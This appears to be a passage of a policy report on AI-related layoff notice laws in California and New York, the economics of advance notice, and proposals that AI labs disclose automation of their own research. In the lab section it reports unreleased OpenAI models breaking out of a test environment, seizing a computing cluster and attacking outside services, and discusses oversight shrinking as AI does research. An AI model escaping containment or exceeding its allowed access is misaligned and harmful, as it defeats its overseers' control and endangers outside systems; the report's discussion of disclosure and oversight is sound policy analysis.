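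Government can use a notice to help the affected workers. In California, the local workforce board can offer job search help and training information before the workers leave, and an employer that agrees to arrange these services must do so within 30 days of the notice. A mayor can plan for lower tax revenue. Labelling a layoff as caused by AI gives the board a reason to offer different help. If it knows that a chatbot has replaced 90 support staff, it can direct them to courses for other occupations instead of to jobs at another call centre.

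An annual report comes too late for any of this, but it can cover much more, including small cuts, reduced hours and positions that companies leave empty. Under New York's bill, the company that shrinks its support team by 90 over two years would report the unfilled positions each year. It would also report the people it hired because of AI, so the state could compare losses with gains. With several years of figures, legislators could see which industries were replacing the most people and whether they were doing it through layoffs or by not hiring. They could use this to decide where to spend training money, or whether a layoff notice law was the right tool.

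The two approaches also burden different employers. Only employers making a large cut have to write a California label, and they are already sending the notice. New York's bill would require annual reports from thousands of businesses, including those where AI has replaced nobody. That breadth makes the figures useful, because large layoffs alone are a poor guide to the rest of the economy.

Both schemes rely on employers to state accurately what AI did. New York has asked about AI on its WARN form since 2025, and no employer cited it in the first year, according to Giella. Governments also have data that do not depend on employers' explanations. *Will California's WARN Act Catch Up With AI* (2026) describes an online dashboard on AI and employment in different sectors, which California's Employment Development Department already runs using unemployment insurance data. Such data can show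 that jobs are disappearing faster in occupations where AI is widely used, including at companies that never file a notice, but not why a particular employer cut its staff.

The National Law Review reports a different suggestion from a commentator named Frazier, that New York work with AI companies to learn sooner how businesses are using AI. An AI company can see when a bank starts using its model to process thousands of customer complaints, possibly months before the bank cuts any jobs. The company usually can't see whether the bank then lays people off, moves them to other work or answers more complaints. Usage data could show a state early which occupations to watch, but the state would still need employers' reports to find out what happened to the workers.

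## The case against a separate duty for AI

Employers opposed SB 951 from its first hearing, and legislators gave way on most of the points they raised. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of trade associations against the bill, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, filed its own objections. They mainly objected that California already had a notice law covering every large layoff, and that a second one for AI would be unfair, confusing and easy to sue under.

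Opponents also objected to the timing. In May 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to review the Cal/WARN Act and recommend changes within 180 days (Burns, *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*, 2026). Andrea Lynch, speaking for the Chamber at the June hearing, said that acting before the agencies reported "risks locking in the wrong policy at exactly the wrong moment" (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Labor and Employment*, 2026). Senator Reyes said at the same hearing that workers about to lose their jobs "should not have to wait months for a report". Newsom signed the bill about seven weeks before the recommendations were due.

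### Workers laid off for other reasons

Suppose two California companies, each with 200 employees, close 60-person support teams, one because it bought a chatbot and the other because it lost its main client. Under the March version of SB 951, the first team would have had 90 days' notice, first claim on the company's other jobs and protection from early dismissal. The second would have had 60 days' notice and neither of the other rights, although its members need new jobs just as badly.

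The Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected to duties "that do not exist for economically driven layoffs of the same size". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) made a similar point about the first-bid provision and the ban on dismissal, which would have widened the gap between workers replaced by AI and other workers.

Sara Flocks of the California Federation of Labor Unions answered with the unions' argument about AI's speed and reach, but also said that no amount of retraining helps if there are no jobs to train for. In that case, 30 more days of notice would not help much either. Existing law gives supporters a better reply. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement noted that Cal/WARN already requires notice when an employer moves a call centre abroad, whatever share of the workforce is affected. This suggests that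 a rule tied to one cause can work, but such a rule could still be unfair to workers laid off because their team lost its client.

The objection is strong against extra rights for one group but much weaker against a label. A label gives the workers replaced by AI some information and takes nothing away from the other team.

### Overlapping rules and lawsuits

The June version would have run alongside Cal/WARN with different rules. It counted independent contractors who had worked for the company for six months, while Cal/WARN counts only employees. A company that replaced 30 employees and 25 contractors would have owed an AI notice to all 55, but no Cal/WARN notice. The AI notice would have gone to city council members and county supervisors, while a Cal/WARN notice goes to the chief elected official. The Assembly privacy committee agreed that these differences would confuse employers and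 moved the AI provisions into Cal/WARN.

Earlier drafts also covered much more than what is usually considered a mass layoff. Because the April version applied to employers of any size, a landscaping firm with eight staff that replaced two office workers, a quarter of its workforce, with scheduling software would have owed them 90 days' notice. The California Landscape Contractors Association complained of "substantial administrative burdens", according to the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026). That draft also counted eliminated positions instead of layoffs, so an employer that moved everyone to new jobs might still have had to give notice. SHRM, the main American association of human resources managers, warned in its *California Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Talking Points* that the bill could capture "routine business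 decisions". These were fair criticisms of the text at the time, but the enacted law keeps Cal/WARN's thresholds and its definition of a layoff.

The worry about lawsuits is harder to assess. The April version let anyone, even people with no stake in the matter, report an employer to the Labor Commissioner. The Chamber predicted that a speculative news story would be enough to set off claims, but a complainant would have needed documents, such as a company's public statements or securities filings.

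The Chamber also cited a study of settlements under the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue over labour law violations on the state's behalf. California businesses paid about $824 million in 2022–23 in cases where those claims overlapped with WARN notices. This is weak evidence about notice laws, because most such claims concern wages and breaks, and a company in enough trouble to lay off staff may also have underpaid them.

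SB 951 as enacted creates no right to sue beyond the one Cal/WARN already gave. Its undefined "substantial part" test could still end up in court, because it is hard to trace a job cut to AI.

### Cities, counties and schools

Public employers asked legislators to exempt them. California law already requires local agencies to negotiate with their unions over changes to working conditions, and many bargain over new technology. School districts follow their own layoff calendar, with notices due by 15 March, and give laid-off staff 39 months to return to the same kind of job, in order of seniority. A right of first bid could have put someone replaced by AI ahead of a colleague already waiting on that list.

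The hiring notice also drew objections. RCRC, an association of rural counties, pointed out in its *Bill of the Week* (2026) that an agency could have to file a report for leaving a single post vacant because better software had made the work quicker, even if nobody lost a job. With penalties of up to $500 a day, a county that overlooked one unfilled clerk's post for three months could have owed about $45,000. Staff of the Assembly's labor committee had recommended requiring notice only above a minimum number of positions, before legislators dropped the hiring notice.

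The enacted law also leaves public bodies outside Cal/WARN. The exclusion protects civil service rules, but a county that replaces 60 benefits clerks with an AI system owes them no notice under the Act. Only clerks with a union can bargain over the change. AB 2530, a bill to bring public agencies under Cal/WARN, stalled in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in 2026.

### Business plans and departing staff

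The April draft would have required employers to name the AI product and its developer, list the tasks the product would take over and justify using it. The Chamber argued that this would expose trade secrets, supplier relationships and plans for new products. It added that a company that blames a layoff on the economy doesn't have to publish its budget.

Legislators dropped the justification by June, and the final text also omits the developer's name. The remaining details, the type of system and the tasks, reveal little about a support department, because customers will discover on a chatbot's first day that it handles refunds. A film or software company might reveal more, since the tasks it automates could hint at an unreleased product two months early. But any WARN notice discloses something of this kind, such as the closing of a laboratory.

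Notice also gives staff a reason to leave before the employer is ready. A company that is replacing its support team may need those people to answer customers until the AI system works, and to check its answers. If the best of them leave early, service suffers and the replacement may be late. Those who stay keep access to customer accounts, which an angry employee could misuse.

These risks are an argument against a longer notice period, and especially against a ban on early dismissal, but not against a label, because they arise in layoffs for other reasons too. The draft that the Senate labor committee considered in April made no exception for misconduct, as the committee's staff pointed out. Under current law, an employer can offer a bonus to workers who stay until the last day, or cut off workers' access and send them home on full pay. Sending home 90 support workers who earn $1,000 a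 week would cost about $770,000 over 60 days.

### Firms that say they are using AI

A duty that depends on the employer's own account of why it cut jobs falls hardest on employers who are open about AI. Suppose two companies each cut 60 jobs for much the same reasons. The first tells investors that AI now does the work, and the second calls the cut a restructuring. Only the first is likely to send a labelled notice and appear in the state's summary of AI job losses. Under the April draft, its openness could also have been used against it, because executives' public statements and shareholder reports could support a complaint to the Labor Commissioner.

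If companies respond by saying less about AI, workers lose information and the state's figures become less accurate. However, some companies want investors to hear about their use of AI, and an employer that boasts of automation to shareholders can't easily deny it to the state. But the law has no separate penalty for leaving out the AI label, so it is still easier for a company to stay quiet than to be candid.

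### Whether dismissal rules discourage hiring

These complaints reflect a general worry that employers will hire fewer people if letting them go is costly. Economists have tested this mostly by studying laws that restrict unfair dismissal, because governments have changed those laws at different times or for only some firms.

Courts in different American states gave dismissed workers new grounds to sue at different times. *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* (Autor, Donohue and Schwab, 2006) uses these differences to compare employment in states that had changed their rules with employment in states that hadn't. One doctrine, which treats an employer's assurances of job security as a contract, reduced the share of people in work by 0.8 to 1.7 percent, or 8,000 to 17,000 jobs in a state with a million people working. Two other doctrines had no reliable effect.

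In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), Autor, Kerr and Kugler studied the same court decisions using data on individual plants. After the rulings, fewer people moved in and out of jobs, fewer new firms opened, and plants used more capital per worker. The last result should worry supporters of AI notice laws, because a rule that makes people more expensive to dismiss may encourage employers to buy machines instead. However, employment also grew strongly, which doesn't fit the earlier study, and the economists called their findings tentative.

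An Italian reform of 1990 allows a cleaner comparison, because it made unfair dismissal more expensive for firms with fewer than 15 employees and left the rules for larger firms alone. In *Effects of employment protection on worker and job flows*, Kugler and Pica (2008) found that hiring and departures then fell at small firms relative to large ones, especially in industries where employment rises and falls a lot. This protected people who already had jobs, because the jobs lasted longer, but made it harder for others to find work.

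These results apply only partly to a 60-day notice law. Under an unfair dismissal law, a worker can dispute the employer's reason, and the employer can't be sure what the dispute will cost. A notice law lets the employer dismiss anyone for any lawful reason and caps the cost at roughly two months' pay, for which the employer usually gets some work. It also applies only to large layoffs, which few employers expect when they hire someone.

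Suppose an employer thinks a new employee on $52,000 has a 2 percent chance each year of losing the job in a large AI layoff. An extra 30 days' notice would cost about $4,300 if the employee did nothing useful in that time, so the expected cost is roughly $86 a year, less than 0.2 percent of the salary. That is unlikely to deter much hiring, but the effect would be larger if layoffs were much more likely, as they may be in the occupations that worry unions most.

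*Labor Laws and Innovation* (Acharya, Baghai and Subramanian, 2013) found that countries with stricter dismissal laws produced more patents and more widely cited ones. A test on American firms, using the coverage rules of the WARN Act, gave a similar result. The paper attributes this to employees taking more risks when they are less likely to lose their jobs over a failed project. Patents are a poor measure of how fast a company adopts AI, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the Chamber's claim that such rules hold back modernisation.

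### The cost to the state

The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost the Employment Development Department $1.8 million up front and at least $400,000 a year. The department doubted that it could change its computer systems by 1 January 2027. The Department of Industrial Relations, which includes the Labor Commissioner, later expected to spend more than $300,000 a year on enforcement. Together, the two departments' yearly costs come to at least $700,000, a little less than 60 days' wages for the 90 support workers.

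These estimates were for earlier versions, which covered cuts of 25 workers, required hiring notices and gave the Labor Commissioner new duties. The enacted law should cost less to run, although the department must still publish summaries and write the 2028 report. None of the estimates include employers' costs.

### A notice law that ignores cause

The Chamber told the June hearing that "a workable solution is within reach". In April its coalition had asked for 60 days' notice, a threshold of 75 employees and no coverage of contractors, which is close to Cal/WARN as it stood. A legislator who accepted the equal treatment argument but wanted more protection could lengthen the notice period or lower the threshold for every layoff. Workers replaced by a chatbot would then get the same 90 days' notice as workers whose employer lost a client. Nobody would need to decide what caused a layoff,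 and a company could not shorten its notice by calling automation a restructuring.

This would cost employers more overall, including struggling companies, which can least afford a long notice period. It would also be hard to pass. In 2023 Newsom vetoed AB 1356, which would have extended Cal/WARN notice from 60 to 90 days whatever the cause of the layoffs. In 2025 he vetoed a bill on AI in hiring and firing decisions, partly for its "unfocused notification requirements", HR Dive reported. SB 951 became law after legislators had reduced it to a labeling requirement.

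A law that ignores cause would also not give the state the information that supporters of labelling want. It could not easily cover companies that stop hiring, either. Employers stop recruiting for a job for many ordinary reasons, and if they had to report every case, the few that involved AI would be hard to find.

A state can collect some of that information without a separate duty. New York's layoff form asks about AI, but workers have the same rights whatever the employer answers. California could do this too, whether or not it also lengthened the notice period for everyone. It would learn less than it will from SB 951 about which tasks the AI is taking over, unless the form asked about those as well.

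## The case for making AI labs report the automation of their own research

When a company replaces its support team with a chatbot, it mainly affects those workers and their community. Automating AI research may affect many more people, because researchers build more capable AI. If AI systems do that work faster than people can, powerful models could arrive before governments, hospitals and software companies are ready for them. Some policy groups therefore want the companies that build the most advanced models, often called labs, to disclose how much of their research AI is doing.

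Existing notice laws would rarely reveal that an AI lab was automating its own research. Suppose a California lab has 400 researchers and lets AI take over choosing and running its experiments. If it moves the researchers to other work, or just hires fewer new ones, it doesn't have to notify anyone. If it dismisses 60 of them in one month because of the change, Cal/WARN requires 60 days' notice, and SB 951 will require the lab to label the notice and list the research tasks that AI is taking over. But the notice would go to the 60 researchers and to officials who help people find work, not to anyone responsible for AI safety.

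### Less time to prepare and fewer people watching

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warned in an August 2026 report that automating AI research could reduce human oversight of the work and bring forward dangers that would otherwise come much later.

Time is a worry because defences take a while to build. IFP's example is Claude Mythos, a model from the lab Anthropic that was a large advance in cybersecurity skills. If hospitals need three months to repair the software flaws that such a model can exploit, they can cope with one advance of that size a year. If one came every month, two more would arrive before they had dealt with the first. In IFP's most worrying scenario, such advances come every week or every day.

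Automating a lab's research could weaken oversight from inside the lab. Researchers who run experiments see how a model behaves, and they can refuse to go on, complain to a manager or contact a regulator. A lab that gives their work to AI has fewer people who could notice a problem. Oversight can also weaken without layoffs, if AI produces results faster than the staff can check them. In July 2026, unreleased models at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services. IFP notes that neither California's nor New York's AI safety law would have required OpenAI to disclose this.

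*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also argues that the longer Congress waits, the harder it will be to set up useful disclosure, because human oversight shrinks as automation grows.

The economic case for plant closing laws is similar, because the company also knows about the change first and other people bear part of the harm. But a worker who gets a warning can start looking for a job, while a member of the public can do little after learning that a lab has automated its research. A lab's warning helps only if a public body can act on it. IFP thinks the US government lacks the institutions to do so, and wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year.

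### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter. It had 1,324 signatures by early August (Willison, 2026). The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Notebookcheck, the non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI organised the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic later backed it as companies.

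The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Such tools might include ways for rival labs or countries to check that the others have slowed down too.

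The letter contains no request that labs disclose anything to the public or the government, no request for advance notice, no threshold at which slowing down should begin, and nothing about researchers who might lose their jobs. Fortune (2026) called its language careful and "slightly vague", and IFP noted that it gives no specific justification for its claims. The wording probably made the letter easier to sign, since it suits both people who want a treaty and people who only want research into monitoring.

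The letter is useful mainly as evidence of what people inside the labs expect. These people know more than outsiders about how well automation is working, although senior staff have a commercial interest in seeming close to a breakthrough.

### What the two proposals would require

IFP's first recommendation is that labs voluntarily publish much more about their research, including which tasks they give to AI, how often people review the results, how the number of human researchers is changing, and how far the models used inside the company are ahead of those on sale. IFP hopes that employees will press their managers to publish and that industry bodies will make it normal, but it recommends against a legal requirement.

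Its second recommendation is legislation on a narrower set of subjects. Congress would protect whistleblowers and require labs to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, report incidents, and publish the documents that describe how their models should behave. IFP thinks bills already before Congress would do most of this. One of them, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require a report on any internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. The report might reach the government before the lab came to rely on the model, but it would be triggered by what the model had done rather than by the lab's plans.

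ARI wants the law to go further. Its rules would apply to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations, which only the largest training runs reach. Each developer would file a confidential report with the government every quarter. The report would center on figures an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power used for research that AI does on its own. It would also state what fraction of the AI's output people examine and whether reviewers can still intervene before the lab uses a result.

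ARI borrowed this design from American securities law, under which listed companies report every quarter and soon after important events. A lab would have to file an extra report within four business days of discovering a material change in how far AI has automated its research.

| Proposal | What labs disclose | Required by law | Who sees it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, research trends | Tasks given to AI, staffing, computing use, model abilities | No | The public | No set date |
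| IFP, risk management | Safety practices, incidents, how models should behave | Yes | The public; the government for incidents | Incidents after they happen |
| ARI, quarterly report | Share of computing used by autonomous AI, amount of human review | Yes | The government, with public summaries on safety and oversight | Every quarter |
| ARI, material change | Gains in automation and any safety measures they set off | Yes | The government | Within four business days of discovery |

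Neither ARI nor IFP proposes a version of the WARN Act or asks for notice before a lab automates its research. If a lab let AI start choosing its experiments on Monday 1 March 2027, a rule like the WARN Act's would require notice by 31 December 2026. Under ARI's plan, the lab would have to tell the government by Friday 5 March if it recognised the change as material on the first day. The public might learn something later from a summary or from the government's annual report. Under IFP's plan, the lab would decide whether to publish anything about the change, unless the change caused an incident.

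ARI's plan leaves some room for earlier warning. Each lab's published safety framework would have to state at what point the lab would notify federal authorities about each type of risk, including automated research. A lab could choose a point before the handover, and a regulator might be able to insist on one, but the plan requires neither.

### How much of the research AI does

The most detailed outside study is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they reviewed test results for released and unreleased models, computing and staffing figures, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models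 on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The models appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the two years up to October 2025.

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, without that help Anthropic would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast.

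The estimate of two is uncertain. METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other labs' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so progress may be slower on work where the answers are less clear.

A lab can also double its pace while people still do the most important parts of the research. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's view that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" that this could change soon. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that its Claude models can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but are still much worse at choosing goals.

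Models showed the same weakness in judgement when METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI did much better in an Anthropic experiment described by IFP, where models proposed and tested ideas on an open problem in AI safety. They achieved a 97 percent improvement in five to seven days, against 23 percent for human researchers with a similar amount of time. But there were only two human researchers, and Anthropic ran the comparison on its own models.

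Staff estimates are less reliable. METR (2026) cited an Anthropic figure of about four times normal productivity and a figure of about twice from its own survey, and noted that both sources urged great caution. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

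Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI to do all of their research by 2028, according to IFP. METR's simple forecast is slower, with AI doing more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032.

### Evidence against a speed-up

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found less sign of a recent change. Its *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. By August 2026, according to IFP, Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent speed-up, although Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, faster trend.

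The two organisations may be measuring different things. Todd guesses in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's index includes more coding and other work that models do as independent agents, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics. If so, Anthropic's index, which the company itself controls, matters more for research automation, because writing code is a large part of AI research.

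In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

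That does not show that AI did the research. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up this stage of training, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, which would produce the same sudden drop. Broader measures of ability also show no matching change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR researchers hypothesize that this mismatch arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs.

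Even a confirmed speed-up would not show how much of a lab's research AI does, or whether people still check that work. Outsiders would need figures like those ARI wants labs to file, such as the share of computing power that AI uses on its own.

### Whether voluntary reports are enough

IFP and ARI disagree most about whether the law should compel labs to report on automation itself. Anthropic has disclosed more than most labs, so it is a good test of IFP's voluntary approach.

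In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that said AI had significantly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which the company's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also thought that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

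The public learned this only because Anthropic invited METR in and let it publish its conclusions. A lab that didn't want the attention could have kept METR out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest. A reporting law would collect such information more routinely, including from labs that don't invite outside evaluators.

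Voluntary disclosure has been growing, which is the strongest point in its favour. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, both support independent evaluators with deep access to the labs. After OpenAI released its loss figures, Kaplan (2026) responded by publishing Anthropic's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that labs rarely share this kind of data. But the labs still choose what to release and when, and each can stop if its rivals don't follow.

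### Trade secrets and foreign rivals

Labs have a real interest in secrecy. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. As a result, readers could not check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion.

ARI proposes sending the details to the government in confidence and exempting them from freedom of information requests. Public summaries would cover only safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive. Officials could then see evidence that METR had to leave out, but the public would still have to trust them. The government would also hold sensitive information about every leading lab in one place, which would attract foreign spies, so the plan depends heavily on how well the government protects that information.

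IFP prefers publication. It argues that most of the leading labs in the United States and China probably already understand the general measures of AI progress, so publishing them would change little. Information about a particular company's automation is more sensitive, but IFP thinks the public interest in it is greater. It makes an exception for new breakthroughs that foreign companies don't know about.

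The amount rivals learn from a lab's report depends on its level of detail. If a lab reports that AI designed 35 percent of its experiments, rivals learn that the approach works but not how to copy it. They would learn far more from a list of the experiments that succeeded. Pachocki accepted that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. That decision covered only one measure of progress, and a company might decide differently about its research methods.

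### Uncertain risks and research abroad

Another objection is that the danger is speculative. IFP concedes much of this, saying that the risks are hard to evaluate with existing evidence and that full automation might only keep progress on its current trend. Labs might run short of data, or the skills AI systems learn on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to other work.

That uncertainty is a good argument against stopping research, but not against reporting on it. ARI points out that the labs now hold the evidence on whether automation leads to runaway progress or stalls, and that they have reasons to keep it private. Published reports would help settle the question, so sceptics who expect progress to stall should want them too. IFP also worries that without preparation, a frightened public could push politicians into crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

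Labs might also move their research to countries without such rules. IFP warns that limits enforced only in the United States could put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. But a quarterly report is a much smaller burden than a limit on research, especially for companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training, and moving would mean relocating staff and finding computing power abroad. ARI would apply its safety standards wherever a developer uses its models. Congress could write the reporting duty the same way, so that an American lab could not escape it by opening a foreign office.

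The objection has more force against advance notice. If a lab had to wait 60 days before using AI for a new part of its research, foreign rivals could keep working. At the pace METR estimates for Anthropic, 60 days of progress equals about four months at the old rate. A lab could avoid much of the delay by giving notice while it was still testing the system, as an employer replacing a support team can. But a lab may hand over its research gradually, with no clear date, like a support team's last day, from which to count back 60 days.

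## Whether notice helps workers, and what it costs employers

The economic case for notice laws depends on how much a warning is worth to a worker and how much output the employer loses by giving one. The best measurements of both come from Sweden. *Mandatory Notice of Layoff, Job Search, and Efficiency* (Cederlöf, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2025) tests a model on records of people who lost their jobs there. The American evidence is older and weaker, and much of it concerns voluntary notice.

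### When longer notice raises output

Workers who learn of a layoff six months ahead, rather than on the last day, can search for a job while still drawing a salary and can afford to turn down a poor offer. In the Swedish model, this gain comes with two losses: people on notice do less work, and some employers delay the layoff, which keeps people from doing something more useful elsewhere.

In the model, as before, a warning is worth *σ* to the worker, mainly through better earnings later, and costs the employer *αy* in lost output. Longer notice raises total production if

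(share of laid-off workers who get notice) × (average of *σ* − *αy*) > (increase in the share of layoffs that employers delay) × (average output lost per delay)

The left side can't be negative, because an employer that would lose more from notice than the worker gains will pay severance instead. Longer notice can therefore reduce production only by delaying layoffs. Employers are most likely to delay when notice greatly reduces productivity, or when the job has lost little of its value and keeping the worker costs little.

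### The Swedish age rule

Swedish law gives workers between one and six months' notice, depending on how long they have been with the employer. Many union agreements for white-collar staff at private companies add another six months for people over 55 with at least ten years' service. One worker can therefore get six months more notice than a colleague born a few months later.

Cederlöf and colleagues studied 10,275 white-collar workers who received notice between 2005 and 2016, when they were 52 to 58 years old. They looked for a jump in outcomes at 55, which the extra notice would explain. Employers did not seem to time their notices around the birthday, since neither the number of people receiving notice nor their backgrounds changed abruptly at 55.

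Workers just over 55 got 2.6 months more notice on average than workers just under 55, who got about 6.7 months. The gap is smaller than the six-month extension partly because some of the older workers did not qualify for it and some employers paid workers to accept less notice. Severance was about 17,000 kronor higher for the older group, or 53 percent of a month's wage. Many people left before their notice ran out, so the older group stayed with their employer only 1.3 months longer.

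Over the next two years, the workers just over 55 spent 1.2 fewer months without a job than those just under 55, who spent 6.8 months without one. The older group did not start new jobs any sooner. Nearly all of the improvement came from staying on the old payroll longer, which shortened the gap before the next job.

The new jobs also paid about 3 percent more for workers with longer notice. Workers just over 55, who got the longer notice, took a pay cut of 6.1 percent when they moved, compared with 9.3 percent for those just under 55. Almost all of this advantage went to people who moved straight from one job to another. In the year after the notice, the older group earned 399,000 kronor and the younger group earned 361,000. From the second year there was no clear difference, and both groups earned about a quarter less than before the layoff.

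The study also compared job searches by employed and unemployed people in three ways, using labour force surveys and public employment service records. The results suggest that a given amount of searching is 12 to 29 percent more likely to produce a job if the person is employed. Workers with long notice searched less than those with short notice, yet found jobs just as quickly and at better pay. The researchers could not tell to what extent being employed makes it easier to aim for better jobs.

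### What notice does to productivity

To measure the cost to employers, Cederlöf and colleagues compared companies that laid off a similar share of their staff but kept the laid-off workers on for different lengths of time after the notice. A company can influence that length by paying people to leave, so the researchers instead used the notice that workers' ages and years of service would have required. They measured output as revenue per worker.

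One study estimated that a worker's productivity falls by 27 to 46 percent after notice, depending on the method, and used an average of 37 percent. Because the figure comes from a company's total revenue, it should include some of the effect on colleagues who keep their jobs. It fits other work the study cites, in which teams produced less during a notice period and absences rose sharply once people knew they were leaving.

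The cost of delay was harder to estimate. The researchers looked at workplaces that had two rounds of layoffs three to six months apart. Swedish rules generally require employers to lay off the newest staff first, so the last person laid off in the first round and the first laid off in the second are very similar. The person laid off later lost earnings equal to about 0.29 of a month's pay for each month of delay.

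### One worker's notice in money

Suppose a white-collar worker turns 55 just before a layoff, gets the average extra notice, and earns the study's average of 31,980 kronor a month, or about $3,100 at the exchange rate of early 2024. The gains and losses in production are as follows.

| | Months of pay | Kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Less time without work, and better pay in the new job | +1.16 | +37,100 |
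| Less output during the notice period | −0.49 | −15,600 |
| Delay of the layoff | −0.38 | −12,200 |
| Net effect on production | +0.29 | +9,300 |

The table leaves out severance because it moves money from the employer to the worker without producing anything. The net gain has a standard error of 0.35 months' pay, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between a loss of about 12,700 kronor and a gain of 31,200. Cederlöf and colleagues conclude that the gains "seem to outweigh the losses", which fairly describes the best estimate, but the data do not rule out that longer notice makes the economy slightly poorer.

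The worker gains about 51,000 kronor, of which 14,000 is severance, and does much better than the economy as a whole. The state probably gains too, by about 13,100 kronor, because it would collect more tax and pay less in unemployment benefits.

The employer pays for much of this. Wages for the extra 1.3 months come to 42,200 kronor. If the worker normally produces as much as the job pays, a 37 percent fall in productivity costs the employer 15,600 kronor over that time. Severance brings the total to just under one month's pay, before payroll taxes. If there is no useful work for the person to do, the total is close to 56,000 kronor.

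The researchers warn against applying their figures to everyone. Older workers with long service may gain more from notice than younger ones. The estimates depend on employers being free to replace notice with severance. The researchers did not measure whether companies hire fewer people when notice gets longer.

That last effect could be large if employers cannot lower wages to cover the cost. Canadian evidence suggests they sometimes can. Friesen (1996), in *The Response of Wages to Protective Labor Legislation*, found that existing staff with a legal right to notice, and in some cases severance, earned more than staff without that right. But starting wages for non-union workers seem to have fallen, so new hires may have paid for part of their own protection. In a model of the Israeli labour market by Tomer Ifergane, presented at the American Economic Association's *The Effects of Advance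 Layoff Notice* (2024), notice also discourages companies from creating jobs. Ifergane still concluded that Israel uses notice too little.

### Notice compared with severance

Workers just over 55 got both more notice and more severance, so comparing them with younger workers cannot show which one helped. Cederlöf and colleagues separated the two with a second comparison. Workers under 55 had no right to extra notice, but they got more severance when many of the coworkers laid off with them were over 55, probably because unions and employers negotiated one package for the whole group.

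An extra month of notice reduced the time without work by 0.6 months and raised pay in the next job by 1.7 percent. An extra 30,000 kronor of severance, roughly a month's pay, lengthened the time without work by 1.5 months and had no effect on pay in the next job.

The severance result is probably too pessimistic a guide to severance laws. Employers pay severance instead of notice mainly when the worker has little to gain from notice, so the workers studied may have been unusual. Card, Chetty and Weber (2007), cited by Cederlöf and colleagues, found that two months' pay under a compulsory severance programme lengthened joblessness by only 10 days. A longer search is also not always bad, since someone who needs to retrain may use the money for that.

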